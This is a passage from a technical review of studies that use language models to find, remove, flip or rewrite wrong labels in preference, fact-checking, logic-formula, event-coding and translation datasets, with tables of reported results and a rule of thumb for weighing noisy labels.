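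Language models classified about 75% of the pairs in SynPref-40M as objective, and over 70% involve seeking information or writing code. This kind of data matters too, because a disputed label on pairs like these often has a correct replacement, which is less true of matters of taste.

### Untested steps and remaining biases

The scores of 85.8 and 88.6 each come from a single model, and the second model's dataset was larger as well as containing flipped labels. Adding 14 million more pairs that the filter had kept would have been a useful control. Unfiltered data didn't help, so size alone is unlikely to explain the gain, but some of it may come from having more good labels of any kind.

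Liu and colleagues tested individual components only in the first iteration of stage one, because each iteration depends on the previous one and annotation takes months. The effect of retrieved human examples might therefore be stronger or weaker once the gold set is large. They compared guided and unguided filtering over eight iterations, but did not run the unguided version through stage two, which handled nearly all the data.

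There is also little evidence on how the flipped data affect a language model's behaviour. In one test, Llama 3.1 8B averaged 40.9 on four benchmarks of responses to instructions after reinforcement learning with the reward model trained on the 26 million kept pairs. It averaged 34.4 with the better of two older Skywork reward models. This supports the filtered data, but the test did not include the reward model trained with flipped pairs.

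Liu and colleagues say that they lacked the resources to verify the flipped pool rigorously, and that some of the pairs they discarded were probably correct and of some use. Skywork describes the model trained on all 40 million pairs as experimental and recommends it only for research or other non-production purposes.

Trained reward models may not be the best selectors for every task. The researchers combined all the language models from their annotation system into a single judge, which averaged 86.0 on the seven benchmarks. This judge beat the reward model trained with flipped pairs on the two benchmarks that focus on correctness, by 89.6 to 87.2 on PPE Correctness and by 87.8 to 83.4 on JudgeBench, but did worse on the other five. The combined judge, though expensive, might therefore have filtered mathematics and code data better.

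Reward models that score well on benchmarks can also have systematic biases. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models, including three trained on the 26 million kept pairs. One of those three led the RewardBench 2 leaderboard at the time. The researchers added a wrong suggestion from the user to questions that each model could otherwise answer correctly. The three Skywork models were less affected than the other two, but they still favoured the wrong answer in 24%, 31% and 43% of cases, compared with 58% and 63% for the others.

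Fein and colleagues also found that several newer reward models sometimes preferred a short wrong answer to a long correct one, probably because their developers had overcorrected for the usual preference for long answers. All five models preferred a wrong answer stated confidently to the same answer stated with doubt. Adding an expression of doubt to the correct answer lowered their accuracy by 22.6% on average.

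These biases may come partly from the underlying language models, since the three Skywork models had the same training data but differed considerably. Filtering does not remove any bias that the reward model shares with the original labels. A reward model that penalises hedging will also reject some correct labels, where the preferred answer is hedged but right and the other is confident but wrong. Removing these pairs loses good examples, while flipping their labels trains the next model to prefer the confident wrong answer.

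## Finding label errors in factual-consistency datasets

It is usually easier to settle whether a source supports a statement than which response is better. People disagree about the second question, so with preference data it is often hard to tell whether a filter or the original label was right. In a study posted in 2024 and published in 2025, Nahum and colleagues used factual-consistency data to check which was correct when language models disagreed with a label, then trained classifiers with the disputed labels removed or flipped.

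The data come from TRUE, a benchmark that puts 11 datasets into one format. Each example has a source text, a second text, and a label of 1 if the second text is factually consistent with the source and 0 if it isn't. The researchers tested 160 examples from each of four datasets. In one example, the source reports that the British government and the National Health Service have set up a coronavirus isolation facility at a particular hospital. The second text repeats this, yet its original label is 0.

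### Two experts settle the disputes

The selector was an ensemble of GPT-4 and PaLM 2, two 2023 models that are now very old. Each model judged every example with four differently worded prompts. The researchers averaged the probabilities the models gave to the labels 0 and 1. The label with the higher average was the ensemble's answer, and that average was its confidence. For the hospital example, the ensemble answered 1 with a confidence of 0.99.

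When the ensemble's label differed from the original, two of the paper's authors judged the example independently, without seeing either label, and then discussed their disagreements. By this standard, between 6.2% and 21.2% of the original labels in the four samples were wrong. Because the samples are small, the researchers also estimated lower limits of 3.0% to 15.8% for the error rates in the full datasets. The true rates could still be higher than the sample figures, since this method misses errors that the ensemble also made.

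The ensemble disputed 182 of the 640 labels, and 84 of those (46%) were wrong. The ensemble was therefore right on about 85% of the examples, compared with 87% for the original labels.

### Precision rises with confidence

The ensemble's confidence predicted fairly well whether a label it disputed was wrong. When it was more than 95% confident, over two thirds of the labels it disputed were wrong. The researchers divided the disputed labels by confidence into five groups of roughly equal size, two of them above 95%. Since 46% of all disputed labels were wrong, at most about a third of those below 95% were wrong.

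The ensemble was therefore a poor annotator over the whole set of disputes but a reasonably good one on the 40% where it was most confident. Its advantage over the original labels was statistically significant only in the highest confidence band, above 99%, and each band holds fewer than 40 examples, so the exact cut-off is unreliable. The cut-off would also differ between models. Nahum and colleagues repeated the analysis for four models separately and found the same general trend, but Llama 3 8B's confidence tracked its accuracy more clearly than Mistral 7B's.

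### Agreement among experts, models and crowd workers

The researchers also measured how consistent each kind of annotator was, using Fleiss's kappa, a version of kappa that works for more than two annotators:

| Annotators | Kappa, all examples | Kappa, disputed examples |
|---|---|---|
| Two experts, before discussion | – | 0.49 |
| Two experts, after discussion | – | 0.85 |
| PaLM 2 with four prompts | 0.75 | 0.70 |
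| GPT-4 with four prompts | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| Mistral 7B with four prompts | 0.46 | 0.31 |
| Llama 3 8B with four prompts | 0.22 | 0.08 |
| The four models with one another | 0.52 | 0.39 |
| Three crowd workers per example | 0.07 | 0.00 |

Nahum and colleagues describe GPT-4 and PaLM 2 as approaching expert-level agreement. That comparison is loose, because the figures for single models measure only how consistent a model's labels are when the prompt changes. A model could repeat the same mistake under all four prompts and get a kappa of 1. Agreement among the four models is the better comparison, and on the disputed examples it was somewhat lower than agreement among the experts before discussion.

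The experts' first figure shows that even these examples can be hard. Of the labels that changed during discussion, 69% went from consistent to inconsistent, usually because one expert had noticed a small contradiction that the other had missed, and a single careful reader would have missed many of these.

The crowd workers agreed only slightly more often than expected by chance, even though the researchers had rejected 49% of the submissions for problems such as copied explanations. The researchers deliberately chose low-cost crowdsourcing, and the workers had no special training. We can infer little from this result about trained workers, who labelled at least two of the original datasets.

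### Removing or flipping the flagged labels

For the training experiment, the researchers used up to 840 further examples from each dataset. They flagged every label that differed from the ensemble's prediction when the ensemble's confidence was above 0.5, 0.75, 0.85 or 0.95, and either removed the flagged examples or flipped their labels. The share of examples flagged seems to have fallen from about 26% at the lowest threshold to 9% at the highest. As a control, they did the same to an equal number of randomly chosen examples.

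They then trained two classifiers, DeBERTa-v3 (a small language model) and a version of it that had already learned a similar task. They scored each one by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the chance that the classifier rates a random consistent text above a random inconsistent one. Each result is the average of five training runs, tested on the labels the experts had corrected.

Flipping labels and removing examples both worked better as the confidence threshold rose. At high thresholds, both significantly outperformed training on the original labels, with gains of up to 4%, and flipping outperformed removing. On the random subsets, neither helped, though removing did better than flipping.

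The share of flagged labels that are wrong explains much of this pattern. Suppose that 12 of every 100 training labels are wrong and that the ensemble disputes 26, including all 12. Suppose also that it disputes nine of the 26 with high confidence and is right about six of those. The earlier rule of thumb, by which N labels with accuracy A are worth N(2A − 1)² perfect ones, values the untouched data at 58 perfect labels. The treatments compare as follows:

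| Flagged labels | Wrong among them | Worth after removing | Worth after flipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 26 disputed labels | 12 | 74 | 52 |
| The 9 disputed with high confidence | 6 | 69 | 67 |
| 9 labels chosen at random | about 1 | 53 | 39 |

When only a small part of the data is flagged, the rule also gives simple thresholds for w, here the share of flagged labels that are wrong. If e is the share of all labels that are wrong, removing the flagged labels is better than leaving them alone when w is above 1/4 + e/2, and flipping them is better than removing them only when w is above 3/4 − e/2. With e at 12%, these thresholds are 31% and 69%. Flipping is better than leaving the labels alone when w is above 50%.

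In a random subset, w equals e, far below all three. Removing such labels only loses data, while flipping them introduces errors, because most of them were correct, and does about four times as much damage. At high confidence, w was a little over two thirds, close to the point where flipping overtakes removing. The rule predicts roughly equal results there, and flipping did slightly better than predicted.

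Nahum and colleagues suggest that flipping labels worked better than removing examples because it keeps more data and because these datasets contain many errors. Another likely reason is that consistent texts were mislabelled as inconsistent more often than the reverse. Of the texts whose labels the experts corrected, 58% were consistent with their source, but a classifier trained on the original labels classified only 36% as consistent. Removing a consistent text that was mislabelled takes away the misleading label, but flipping its label also gives the classifier a correct example of something it tends to get wrong.

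The rule does worse at the lowest threshold. It predicts that removing all disputed labels should help most, but in the experiment, removing only the most confidently disputed ones worked better. Disputed examples are probably harder than average, so removing them may hurt a classifier more than a simple count suggests. The calculation also leaves out some mistakes that remain in the data because the ensemble shares them with the original labels.

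These results agree with PrefCleanBench, where flipping the labels that GPT-4o disputed without any confidence threshold (as in the first row of the table) also did harm. The random subsets are the control that PrefCleanBench lacked, and they show that the gain comes from which examples the ensemble flagged.

Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model*, got the same result for removal with a very different detector, which examines how each training image would change the classifier that learned from it and uses no language model. Removing the flagged images raised test accuracy in all 22 settings with noisy labels, by 11.5 points on average, while removing the same number of random images did not. Nearly all the flagged labels were wrong, but the detector's proposed replacement was the true class for a median of only 73% of wrong labels. Relabelling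 carries this extra risk when there are more than two classes, because a wrong label can be replaced with another wrong one.

### Ratings of summaries

The researchers repeated part of the study on SummEval, a collection of 1,600 machine-written summaries rated from 1 to 5 for relevance, coherence, consistency and fluency. They treated the median rating of five crowd workers as the original label and the median of three experts as the trusted standard. The selector was an ensemble of GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash, again with four prompts each. They counted a rating as disputed only if the ensemble's rating differed from it by more than one point, since a gap between 4 and 5 may be a matter of taste.

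On SummEval, the models' ratings were closer to the experts' than the crowd's were at every level of confidence, though the models were again most reliable when they confidently disagreed with the crowd. This is expected if the original labels are poor, and the crowd's ratings barely correlated with the experts'. Labels this poor are better replaced than filtered. But users of SummEval normally rely on the expert ratings, so the comparison simulates a badly labelled dataset and doesn't show errors in the real one. The researchers also didn't train any models on the corrected ratings.

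The crowd workers agreed with one another fairly well, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.50, compared with 0.58 among the experts and 0.58 between the two models. Inconsistency therefore does not fully explain the crowd workers' poor results, since annotators can agree with one another and still differ from the experts.

### Disputes raised by stronger models

Later studies have used stronger models to look for label errors. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Seo, Han and colleagues, 2025) is the closest follow-up, and it covers 1,749 examples from 14 fact-checking datasets. The study collected every example on which at least one of four models, including o3-mini and GPT-4o, disagreed with the label. Models then assessed the reasoning behind each disagreement in three further judgments, and people reviewed the 344 examples that passed all three.

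In *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026*, Philippov, Salman and colleagues (2026) studied labels that give the dictionary sense of a word in a sentence. They flagged a label if at least six of eight versions of GPT-5.5 disputed it. Three professional lexicographers then chose a sense without knowing which sense was the original label and which was the model's choice. In *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026) flagged answers in cybersecurity tests when a majority of models disputed them, and an automated checker with web search reviewed the flagged answers.

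| Study | Disputed labels checked | Original label wrong | Unclear or undecided | Original label right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nahum and colleagues | 182 | 46% | – | 54% |
| Seo and colleagues | 344 | 34% | 46% | 20% |
| Philippov and colleagues | 363 | 58% | 15% | 26% |
| Berriche and colleagues | 998 | 24% | 11% | 65% |

The figures show that a newer model doesn't guarantee a precise filter, but they don't isolate the effect of model strength, because the tasks, flagging rules and checkers all differ. Berriche and colleagues used both strong models and small specialised ones, and many of the questions test recall of particular facts, so several models may have lacked the same knowledge. Only 24% of the disputed labels were wrong, so flipping them would do clear harm, and by the rule of thumb even removing them would not be worth the lost data.

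The large unclear group in Seo and colleagues' study matters more for the choice between removing an example and flipping its label. In these cases, a text might use a nickname that the source never explains, or round a number. Flipping the label would replace one debatable answer with another, while removing the example is reasonable whichever answer one prefers. Removal is sensible for 80% of the 344 disputes, while flipping is right for only 34%. Nahum and colleagues' experts resolved nearly all their disagreements, which may have hidden some similar ambiguity, but Seo's reviewers read the models' reasoning before deciding, and it could have swayed them.

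*Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025) suggests keeping some faulty questions in a test of medical calculations and relabelling them as having no answer.

The strongest models are sometimes rarely at fault when their answers are marked wrong. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun et al., 2026), physicists reviewed questions that GPT-5.6 Sol had failed on every attempt, including 22 from a set of undergraduate problems. They blamed the question or its reference answer for 18 of those 22 failures, the automatic grader for three and the model for one. Repeated failure flagged likely errors in the dataset, much as high confidence did in the TRUE study. The physicists excluded all 18 questions, some of which may have been too ambiguous for a new label to fix.

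The result also depends on the checker. *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026) searched the 8,552 test pairs of Anthropic-HH for errors. Gemini 3.1 Pro confirmed 191, but at least two of three models confirmed only 118, and all three confirmed only 38. A precision figure based on one model's judgment, like the one for cybersecurity, could therefore change a lot with a different checker.

Few of these studies check the labels that nobody disputed. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) checked them, using the pattern of right and wrong answers from 114 models to flag suspect items. Of the flagged items, 81% were mislabelled or subjective, compared with 3% of the unflagged ones, so the method missed little there. Results were much less consistent for images in *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026), where two model judges together caught about two thirds of the wrong labels in part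 of one benchmark and almost none in another.

Philippov and colleagues also provide the best evidence that a strong model can improve training data as an annotator. They had GPT-5.5 relabel all 226,036 examples in SemCor, a standard training set for word senses, which changed 21% of the labels and cost $866. Three older classifiers, retrained on the new labels with no other changes, gained between 2.4 and 3.4 points on a test set with its original human labels. Two of them gained more than five points on a version of the test that people had since corrected. GPT-5.5 did not change the original test labels, so the gains on them are hard to explain unless most of the training-label changes that mattered were corrections. The researchers did not train the classifiers on a version with the disputed examples removed, so it remains unclear whether GPT-5.5 would have helped even more as a selector.

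## Judging a given annotation or writing a new one: logic formulas, event records and free text

Rejecting the label on a preference pair identifies the correct one, because there are only two, but rejecting a translation, a logical formula or an event record reveals almost nothing about what should replace it. Selection should therefore have a larger advantage for these more complex annotations, provided that models can recognise the correct ones.

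### Verdicts and corrections on logical formulas

In *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS*, Brunello, Curaba and colleagues (2026) studied two datasets that pair English sentences with formulas in first-order logic, a formal language built from terms such as "for all", "and", "not" and "if". Two reviewers trained in logic checked 275 items from FOLIO and 100 from MALLS, and found wrong formulas in 42.5% of the FOLIO items and 42% of the MALLS items. Some FOLIO items are stories of about six sentences, and a wrong formula for any one sentence makes the whole item wrong.

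One MALLS sentence reads "A vacation is relaxing if it includes beautiful scenery and enjoyable activities." Its original formula was

∀x (Vacation(x) ∧ Relaxing(x) → BeautifulScenery(x) ∧ EnjoyableActivities(x)),

which means that every relaxing vacation has the scenery and the activities. That reverses the condition. The corrected formula is

∀x (Vacation(x) → (BeautifulScenery(x) ∧ EnjoyableActivities(x) → Relaxing(x))).

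A model can reject the original formula just by noticing that the implication arrow points the wrong way, but to write a correct replacement it also has to get everything else right, including whether "if" here also means "only if".

In the main experiment, a model received the sentence, the existing formula and a list of the symbols it could use. It answered "yes" if the formula was right, "no" if it was wrong, and "?" if it was unsure or the sentence was ambiguous. After a "no" or "?" it also wrote a replacement. A theorem prover then tested whether the final formula was logically equivalent to the reviewers' version. In another version, the model ignored the original formula, wrote its own and judged that.

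The table gives the share of final formulas that were correct after each verdict. The figures are averages over three models (Gemma 4 31B, Qwen3 30B and GPT-4o-mini) and three datasets:

| Verdict | Model judged the original formula | Model judged its own formula |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes", formula kept | 93.3% | 84.3% |
| "No", formula replaced | 51.4% | 45% |
| "?", formula replaced | 28.3% | 30.8% |

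The third dataset, GGC, is a control with 213 items whose formulas are all correct, so every original a model accepts there is right. Without GGC, the average accuracy of accepted originals is about 90%.

The gap between 90% and 51% exaggerates the advantage of selection, because the models rejected formulas mostly for sentences that are hard to formalise. A fairer comparison is with the formulas that the same model writes for every sentence. Brunello and colleagues report these too, and Gemma's results were the best:

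| | FOLIO | MALLS |
|---|---|---|
| Original formulas that were correct | 57.5% | 58% |
| Gemma's own formulas that were correct | 74.2% | 86.0% |
| Gemma's own, unambiguous sentences only | 82.7% | 93.9% |
| Originals accepted by Gemma that were correct | over 97% | over 97% |
| Share of originals that Gemma accepted | about half | about half |

Gemma was therefore clearly more accurate as a selector than as an annotator of the same items. Some of the advantage comes from dropping ambiguous sentences, for which several formulas are defensible but only one counts as correct. That can't explain all of it, because Gemma's own formulas were less accurate than the accepted originals even on unambiguous sentences. The accepted half is probably also easier in other ways. Brunello and colleagues warn that training only on it may leave out the most challenging examples, but they did not train a model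 on it to test the effect.

A second judgment matters because the models' approval of their own formulas was less reliable than their approval of the original ones. Averaged over FOLIO and MALLS, the models' own formulas were right 69% of the time and the originals 58% of the time, but the mistakes in the originals were less likely to be ones that the judging model would also make.

### Recognising a formula the model would not have written

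Unlike with two-way labels, replacing only the formulas that the model rejects can give a different dataset from having it write every formula, because the model may accept a correct formula that it would have failed to write.

GGC shows most clearly that recognising a correct formula can be easier for a model than producing one, an advantage that a selector of preference pairs doesn't have. When the models kept the formulas they accepted and replaced the rest, the dataset lost at most 5% of its accuracy. If they had rewritten every formula, only about 79% to 83% would have been correct, judging by how much human review the rewritten data needed.

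On MALLS, where many of the original formulas were wrong, keeping or replacing each original worked about as well as writing every formula from scratch. A reviewer had to check only 5% of the formulas Gemma had kept or replaced to bring the set to 90% accuracy, so it must have been between 85% and 90% accurate before the review. The formulas Gemma wrote from scratch were 86% accurate.

Brunello and colleagues recommend using the verdicts to direct human reviewers, who would start with the "?" items and leave the "yes" items until last. In a simulation with a reviewer who never errs, this order brought FOLIO to 90% accuracy after 20% of the items had been reviewed. Reaching the same accuracy by reviewing the original dataset in random order required checking 76% of the items. Gemma's verdicts were somewhat less useful when the prompt told it to assume the formula was wrong until a search for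 flaws had failed.

### Event records: experts check the model

Event coding turns news reports into database records with fields such as the place, the attackers and the number of people killed. In *Large Language Models Are Effective Human Annotation Assistants*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested language models on this task with the Global Terrorism Database. The model proposes the values and human experts accept or replace them, which reverses the usual roles.

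The experts filled in nine fields for 212 sets of news reports, with each set meant to cover a single event. They adopted the model's values in about 60% of cases, and the work took 25% less time than it did without those values. Adoption ranged from 92% for the country to 40% for the location.

This range fits the idea that annotation gets harder as the number of possible answers grows, since there are about 200 countries and far more possible locations. But Gu and colleagues mostly blame the instructions, which define the country strictly but leave it unclear whether a location should be a region or a specific site. An expert who replaces a province with a village makes the record more precise but may not be correcting an error. Adoption can therefore understate accuracy, though it can also overstate it if experts accept a wrong value because it is already on the screen. That second effect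 was probably modest, because experts who had not seen the model's values still agreed with them more than 55% of the time.

When the reports gave no value for a field, most of the models that Gu and colleagues tested recognised this in only about a quarter of cases and invented a value, such as a casualty count, in the rest. A pipeline with no expert to delete the invented numbers would record them as fact.

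Before anyone can fill in the fields, someone has to work out which reports describe the same event. Experts sorted 500 documents into 371 groups. The best method, which used GPT-4o-mini, reproduced 203 of them exactly, compared with 12 for the word-matching system already in use, but it still got nearly half of the groups at least partly wrong. GPT-4o-mini is a small and now old model, but Gu and colleagues found that larger ones did not necessarily do much better.

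### GPT-4 as a checker of MAVEN labels

Li, Sree and Ringenberg (2025), in *Assessing Crowdsourced Annotations with LLMs*, gave the model the more usual job of checking people's work. In MAVEN, crowd workers marked the words that signal an event and gave each one a type from a fixed list. GPT-4 judged 113 of these labels, and Li and colleagues compared its verdicts with those of human evaluators from an earlier study:

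| | Evaluators accepted the label | Evaluators rejected the label |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 accepted | 72 | 15 |
| GPT-4 rejected | 14 | 12 |

Agreement was 74.3%, with a kappa of only 0.286. Even so, removing the labels that GPT-4 rejected would raise the share of acceptable labels from 76% to 83%, while discarding 23% of the data.

Replacing the rejected labels would have made the data worse. GPT-4 also suggested new event types, which the researchers did not score. The table shows that even if every suggestion for a wrong label had been right, using them all would have fixed 12 labels and spoiled 14.

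The sample is small and comes entirely from sentences in which the evaluators had disputed at least one label. GPT-4 also had no definitions of the event types. Li and colleagues attribute six of its 14 mistaken rejections to this, because it read the type names literally. For example, it rejected "Placing" for a business district, though in MAVEN that type covers things that are located somewhere. Including definitions in the prompt would probably have made GPT-4 a better filter.

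The evaluators also made mistakes. They had accepted "Convincing" as the type for "prevailed" in a sentence about a battle. GPT-4 rejected it and suggested "Winning", which the researchers thought was right. The true share of justified rejections may therefore be somewhat higher than 12 in 26.

### Customer support: 250 categories and 10,000 documents

Tsymbalov (2025), in *Large Language Models in the Task of Automatic Validation*, worked with a company whose classifier sorts customers' messages into about 250 types of request. Language models were asked either to check the classifier's top label with a yes or no, or to pick the right label from its five best guesses. Labels from highly qualified experts served as the trusted standard.

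Llama 3.3 70B answered 87% of the yes-or-no questions correctly, but when it had to pick from five labels, only 41% of its choices were right. For Qwen2.5 32B, the figures were 81% and 54%. These gaps are not strong evidence that checking is easier than choosing, because the two tasks used different messages and most of the proposed labels in the yes-or-no test were correct. Always answering "yes" would have scored about 80% in Llama's case. Llama caught only 46% of the wrong labels, and using it as a filter would have raised the share of correct labels from about 80% to 88%.

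The results are also inconsistent. Llama, Qwen and the company's regular annotators supposedly judged the same messages, but the reported rates imply that 80% of the proposed labels were correct in Llama's test, 72% in Qwen's and 60% in the annotators'. Comparisons between the models, or between models and people, are therefore unreliable.

Tsymbalov also deliberately damaged the classifier's training data. Deleting examples lowered its accuracy faster than relabelling them as the most similar type of request. With Khan and Misri's small classifier, by contrast, plausible wrong labels did more harm than losing the same share of the data. The most likely explanation is that many of the 250 request types overlap, so the most similar wrong label is often almost right. Deletion can also remove most of the examples of a rare type. When many categories overlap, a filter that discards every example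 with a doubtful label could easily do more harm than good.

The Airbnb system in *Agent-in-the-Loop* has an even larger set of possible answers. One of its annotations records missing knowledge, meaning a policy or other document that the support agent needed but the system had not retrieved. The collection holds about 10,000 documents, and agents sometimes rely on practices that nobody has written down. The designers left these labels to people without testing how well a model would write them.

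Checking the labels is easier, because the model can compare each label with the conversation. If an agent told a customer the amount of a refund and none of the listed documents contains that amount, the agent probably left something off the list.

The model's filter, which also covers the other kinds of annotation, produced the modest gains in retrieval and citation quality described earlier. It removed 34.5% of the examples used to train the model that writes replies, a far larger share than it removed from the search models' training examples. The helpfulness and correctness of the replies hardly changed despite this loss.

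However, three of the five scores without the filter match, to three decimal places, those of a system trained on older annotations that people had made offline. Either the new annotations help on those measures only when filtered, or one of the tables contains a mistake.

### Ten translations merged into one

A model can also combine several human answers into a new one. In *Human-LLM Hybrid Text Answer Aggregation for Crowd Annotations*, Li (2024) gave GPT-4 ten English translations of each short Japanese sentence, written by different crowd workers. GPT-4 inferred what the original meant without seeing the Japanese and wrote its own English version. This is annotation, but with much more human input than usual.

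Li compared this with algorithms that pick one of the ten existing translations. The one in the table below, called RASA, converts each translation into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then looks for the translation closest to the group's average. Workers who are usually close to the average count for more. Li also pooled the ten translations with five merged versions by GPT-4 and five by other crowd workers, and had the algorithms pick from all 20. The scores measure overlap with a reference translation on a scale from 0 to 1 (METEOR):

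| Dataset | Average worker | Picked from the ten by RASA | Written by GPT-4 | Picked from all 20 (best algorithm) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| J1 (250 sentences) | 0.376 | 0.475 | 0.505 | 0.524 |
| T1 (100 sentences) | 0.377 | 0.472 | 0.429 | 0.461 |
| T2 (100 sentences) | 0.363 | 0.465 | 0.428 | 0.463 |

GPT-4 improved on the average worker in all three datasets, but picking an existing translation did better in two of them. On another measure, which compares meaning instead of wording, picking was slightly better in all three. If one of the ten workers has translated the sentence well and an algorithm finds that translation, a rewrite can add little. Adding the merged versions to the pool helped only on J1. GPT-4's five versions of a sentence were nearly the same, so they gave the algorithms few new options.

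The results slightly favour selection, but the selector is a simple algorithm that relies on agreement among people. Li did not ask GPT-4 to pick the best of the ten translations or to translate the Japanese sentence. GPT-4 might well have done better than any of the methods in the table if it had seen the original.

### How much the number of possible answers matters

Of these studies, only Brunello and colleagues' tested the same model as a selector and as an annotator on the same items. Tsymbalov tested the same models in both roles but on different messages, and Li compared picking with writing on the same sentences but with different judges. Gu and colleagues tested models only as annotators, and the MAVEN and Airbnb studies scored them only as selectors.

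The formula study supports the prediction that selection has a large advantage when there are many possible answers. It also shows that shared mistakes can occur even when the number of possible answers is very large. When Gemma wrote formulas for the 100 MALLS sentences using the original symbols, 66 were equivalent to the original formulas. Only 58 of the 100 original formulas were correct, so at least eight of the 66 matches (12%) repeated a mistake.

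Some of these shared mistakes may come from symbols that were badly chosen in the original data. Others probably arise because a sentence has only a few plausible readings. For example, "either A or B" may or may not allow both, and "if" may or may not mean "only if". GPT-4 wrote the MALLS formulas, and another language model could easily prefer the same reading. The number of plausible wrong answers therefore matters more than the number of possible ones, and the number of plausible ones can be close to one even for free text.

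None of the studies varies only the number of possible answers, so it isn't clear how quickly the selector's advantage grows with that number. The difference between countries and locations in the terrorism records is suggestive, but the instructions for the two also differ in clarity. A better test would give a model the same sentences several times, with two, five or 20 candidate formulas to choose from, and then with none, so that it has to write its own.

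## Keeping only the labels a model is sure of

In most of the comparisons so far, only the selector could leave cases out. But an annotator can also abstain, which means labelling only the pairs on which it is confident. The share of pairs it labels is its coverage. If an annotator that abstains produces labels as clean as a selector's, then much of the selector's advantage comes from avoiding hard cases, and the original labels matter less than they seem to.

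### A weak model's most confident labels

In *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026) trained a small model to score responses, using human labels on 30% of the preference pairs. The model then labelled the other 70% by choosing the higher-scoring response in each pair, with the gap between the two scores serving as its confidence. They trained a larger model with DPO on only the labels with the widest gaps, without using the human labels for those pairs.

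The researchers used a 125-million-parameter OPT model to label data for a 1.3-billion-parameter one, and a Qwen2.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters to label data for one with 7 billion. The pairs came from Anthropic-HH, which has a harmlessness half and a helpfulness half. The scores below are the share of test prompts on which a reward model from the Skywork-Reward-V2 project preferred the trained model's response to that of the same model before DPO. The paper has two sets of results for human labels, and the table includes both:

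| Larger model and data | Most confident 30% of weak labels | All weak labels | All weak labels, weighted by confidence | Human labels, first result | Human labels, second result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT, harmlessness | 72.3 | 67.4 | 72.9 | 66.2 | 69.2 |
| OPT, helpfulness | 70.1 | 66.8 | 72.7 | 66.4 | 70.2 |
| OPT, both halves | 67.7 | 65.9 | 69.9 | 64.4 | 71.9 |
| Qwen, harmlessness | 70.6 | 66.9 | 72.0 | 65.1 | 65.7 |
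| Qwen, helpfulness | 58.7 | 52.3 | 70.8 | 54.4 | 58.5 |
| Qwen, both halves | 71.3 | 63.2 | 75.2 | 61.8 | 72.7 |

Letting the annotator abstain clearly helped. Training on the most confident 30% of the weak labels beat training on all of them in all six comparisons, by an average of 3.3 points for OPT and 6.1 for Qwen. Each result comes from a single training run, but such a consistent gain is unlikely to be chance.

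Afzali and colleagues also conclude that the confident labels beat full human labelling, but this is much less certain. The confident labels beat the first set of human results in every row. Against the second set, they clearly win only on harmlessness, roughly tie on helpfulness, and lose when the two halves are combined. The second set includes human labels for the 30% of pairs that trained the small model, but these don't explain the difference, since the paper elsewhere reports 71.5% for OPT and 71.1% for Qwen on the combined data without them.

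The measure may also favour one side, because models trained on human labels and models trained on weak labels may have had different baselines to beat. Before DPO, each larger model learned to imitate the responses that its own labels had marked as chosen, and the score is the final model's win rate against that earlier version.

More accurate labels could explain the gain over the full set of weak labels. The small models agreed with people on about 64% of the combined data. By the earlier rule of thumb for converting noisy labels into perfect ones, the most confident 30% of labels would be as useful as the full set if about 76% of them were right, which seems plausible. To match a full set of human labels that are 75% accurate, about 96% of them would have to be right, which is hard to believe for a model with 125 million parameters. Something else probably helped in the cases where the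 confident labels did beat the human ones.

One possible explanation is that filtering by confidence removes pairs with no good answer. Afzali and colleagues print examples of low-confidence pairs where the small model and the human label disagree. In one, the two responses are identical, and in another, both responses help the user steal money. Dropping such pairs should improve any dataset, whoever labelled it. Training on the human labels for the same 30% of pairs would test this explanation, but the study does not include that comparison.

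### Weighting instead of cutting

A cut-off at 30% is arbitrary, and the best cut-off differed between datasets. The main method in the paper, confidence-weighted preference optimisation, therefore keeps every pair and multiplies its training loss by

C = 2σ(s₁ − s₂) − 1,

where s₁ is the small model's score for the response it prefers and s₂ its score for the other. If the two scores are equal, C is 0 and the pair has no effect. As the gap widens, C approaches 1.

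The rule of thumb gives a reason for this particular formula. Suppose that σ(s₁ − s₂) is the true probability p that the label is right, so that C = 2p − 1. Labels with weights w are then worth about

(Σ w(2p − 1))² / Σ w²

perfect ones, and this is largest when each weight is proportional to 2p − 1. A cut-off is a cruder set of weights, all 0 or 1, so it can't do better as long as the confidence is accurate. Weighting did beat the 30% cut-off in all six rows, by 0.6 to 3.9 points in five of them and by 12.1 in the sixth. Using p itself as the weight, which leaves a coin-toss label with half the influence of a certain one, lowered the average for Qwen from 72.7% to 69.4%.

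The weighted method also beat the second, stronger set of human results in five rows of the table, and did so for both larger models on a dataset of summaries. The evidence for preferring confident model labels to human ones is therefore stronger for weighting than for filtering.

All of this depends on how well the small model's confidence predicts its accuracy, which can change with the data. Afzali and colleagues also tried a setup in which the larger model generated new responses during training and the small model labelled them. With Qwen2.5 3B as the larger model, the weighted method scored 55.1% on Anthropic-HH, compared with 85.3% when a separate reward model of similar size labelled the responses. The small model's labels without weights gave 56.3%, so weighting by confidence no longer helped. The small model had been trained on a fixed set of older responses, and the new ones were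 quite different.

### Unanimity as a measure of confidence

When several models label the same pair, their agreement can also be used as a measure of confidence. Unlike a committee that cleans existing labels, these models have no original label to check. In *Don't Count the Edits, Judge by the Outcome Alone*, models from three companies chose the better of two grammar corrections, and the filter kept only the pairs on which all the models agreed, which were 59.9% of the 8,093 pairs.

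In the earlier comparison with human consensus, agreement was 77.4% for unanimous labels and 57.9% for split ones. The comparison covers so few pairs that the margin of error on the difference is about 27 points, so the true difference could easily be zero.

The study also compared the three models with an existing set of human preferences. Individually, the models matched the human choice on 75.5% to 80.5% of pairs, and their majority vote did so on 79.0%. When all three agreed, they matched it on 83.1%, only 2.6 points more than the best single model. If their errors had been independent, unanimous choices would have been right about 98% of the time. Noise in the human preferences accounts for some of the gap between 83.1% and 98%, but much of it probably comes from errors the models share.

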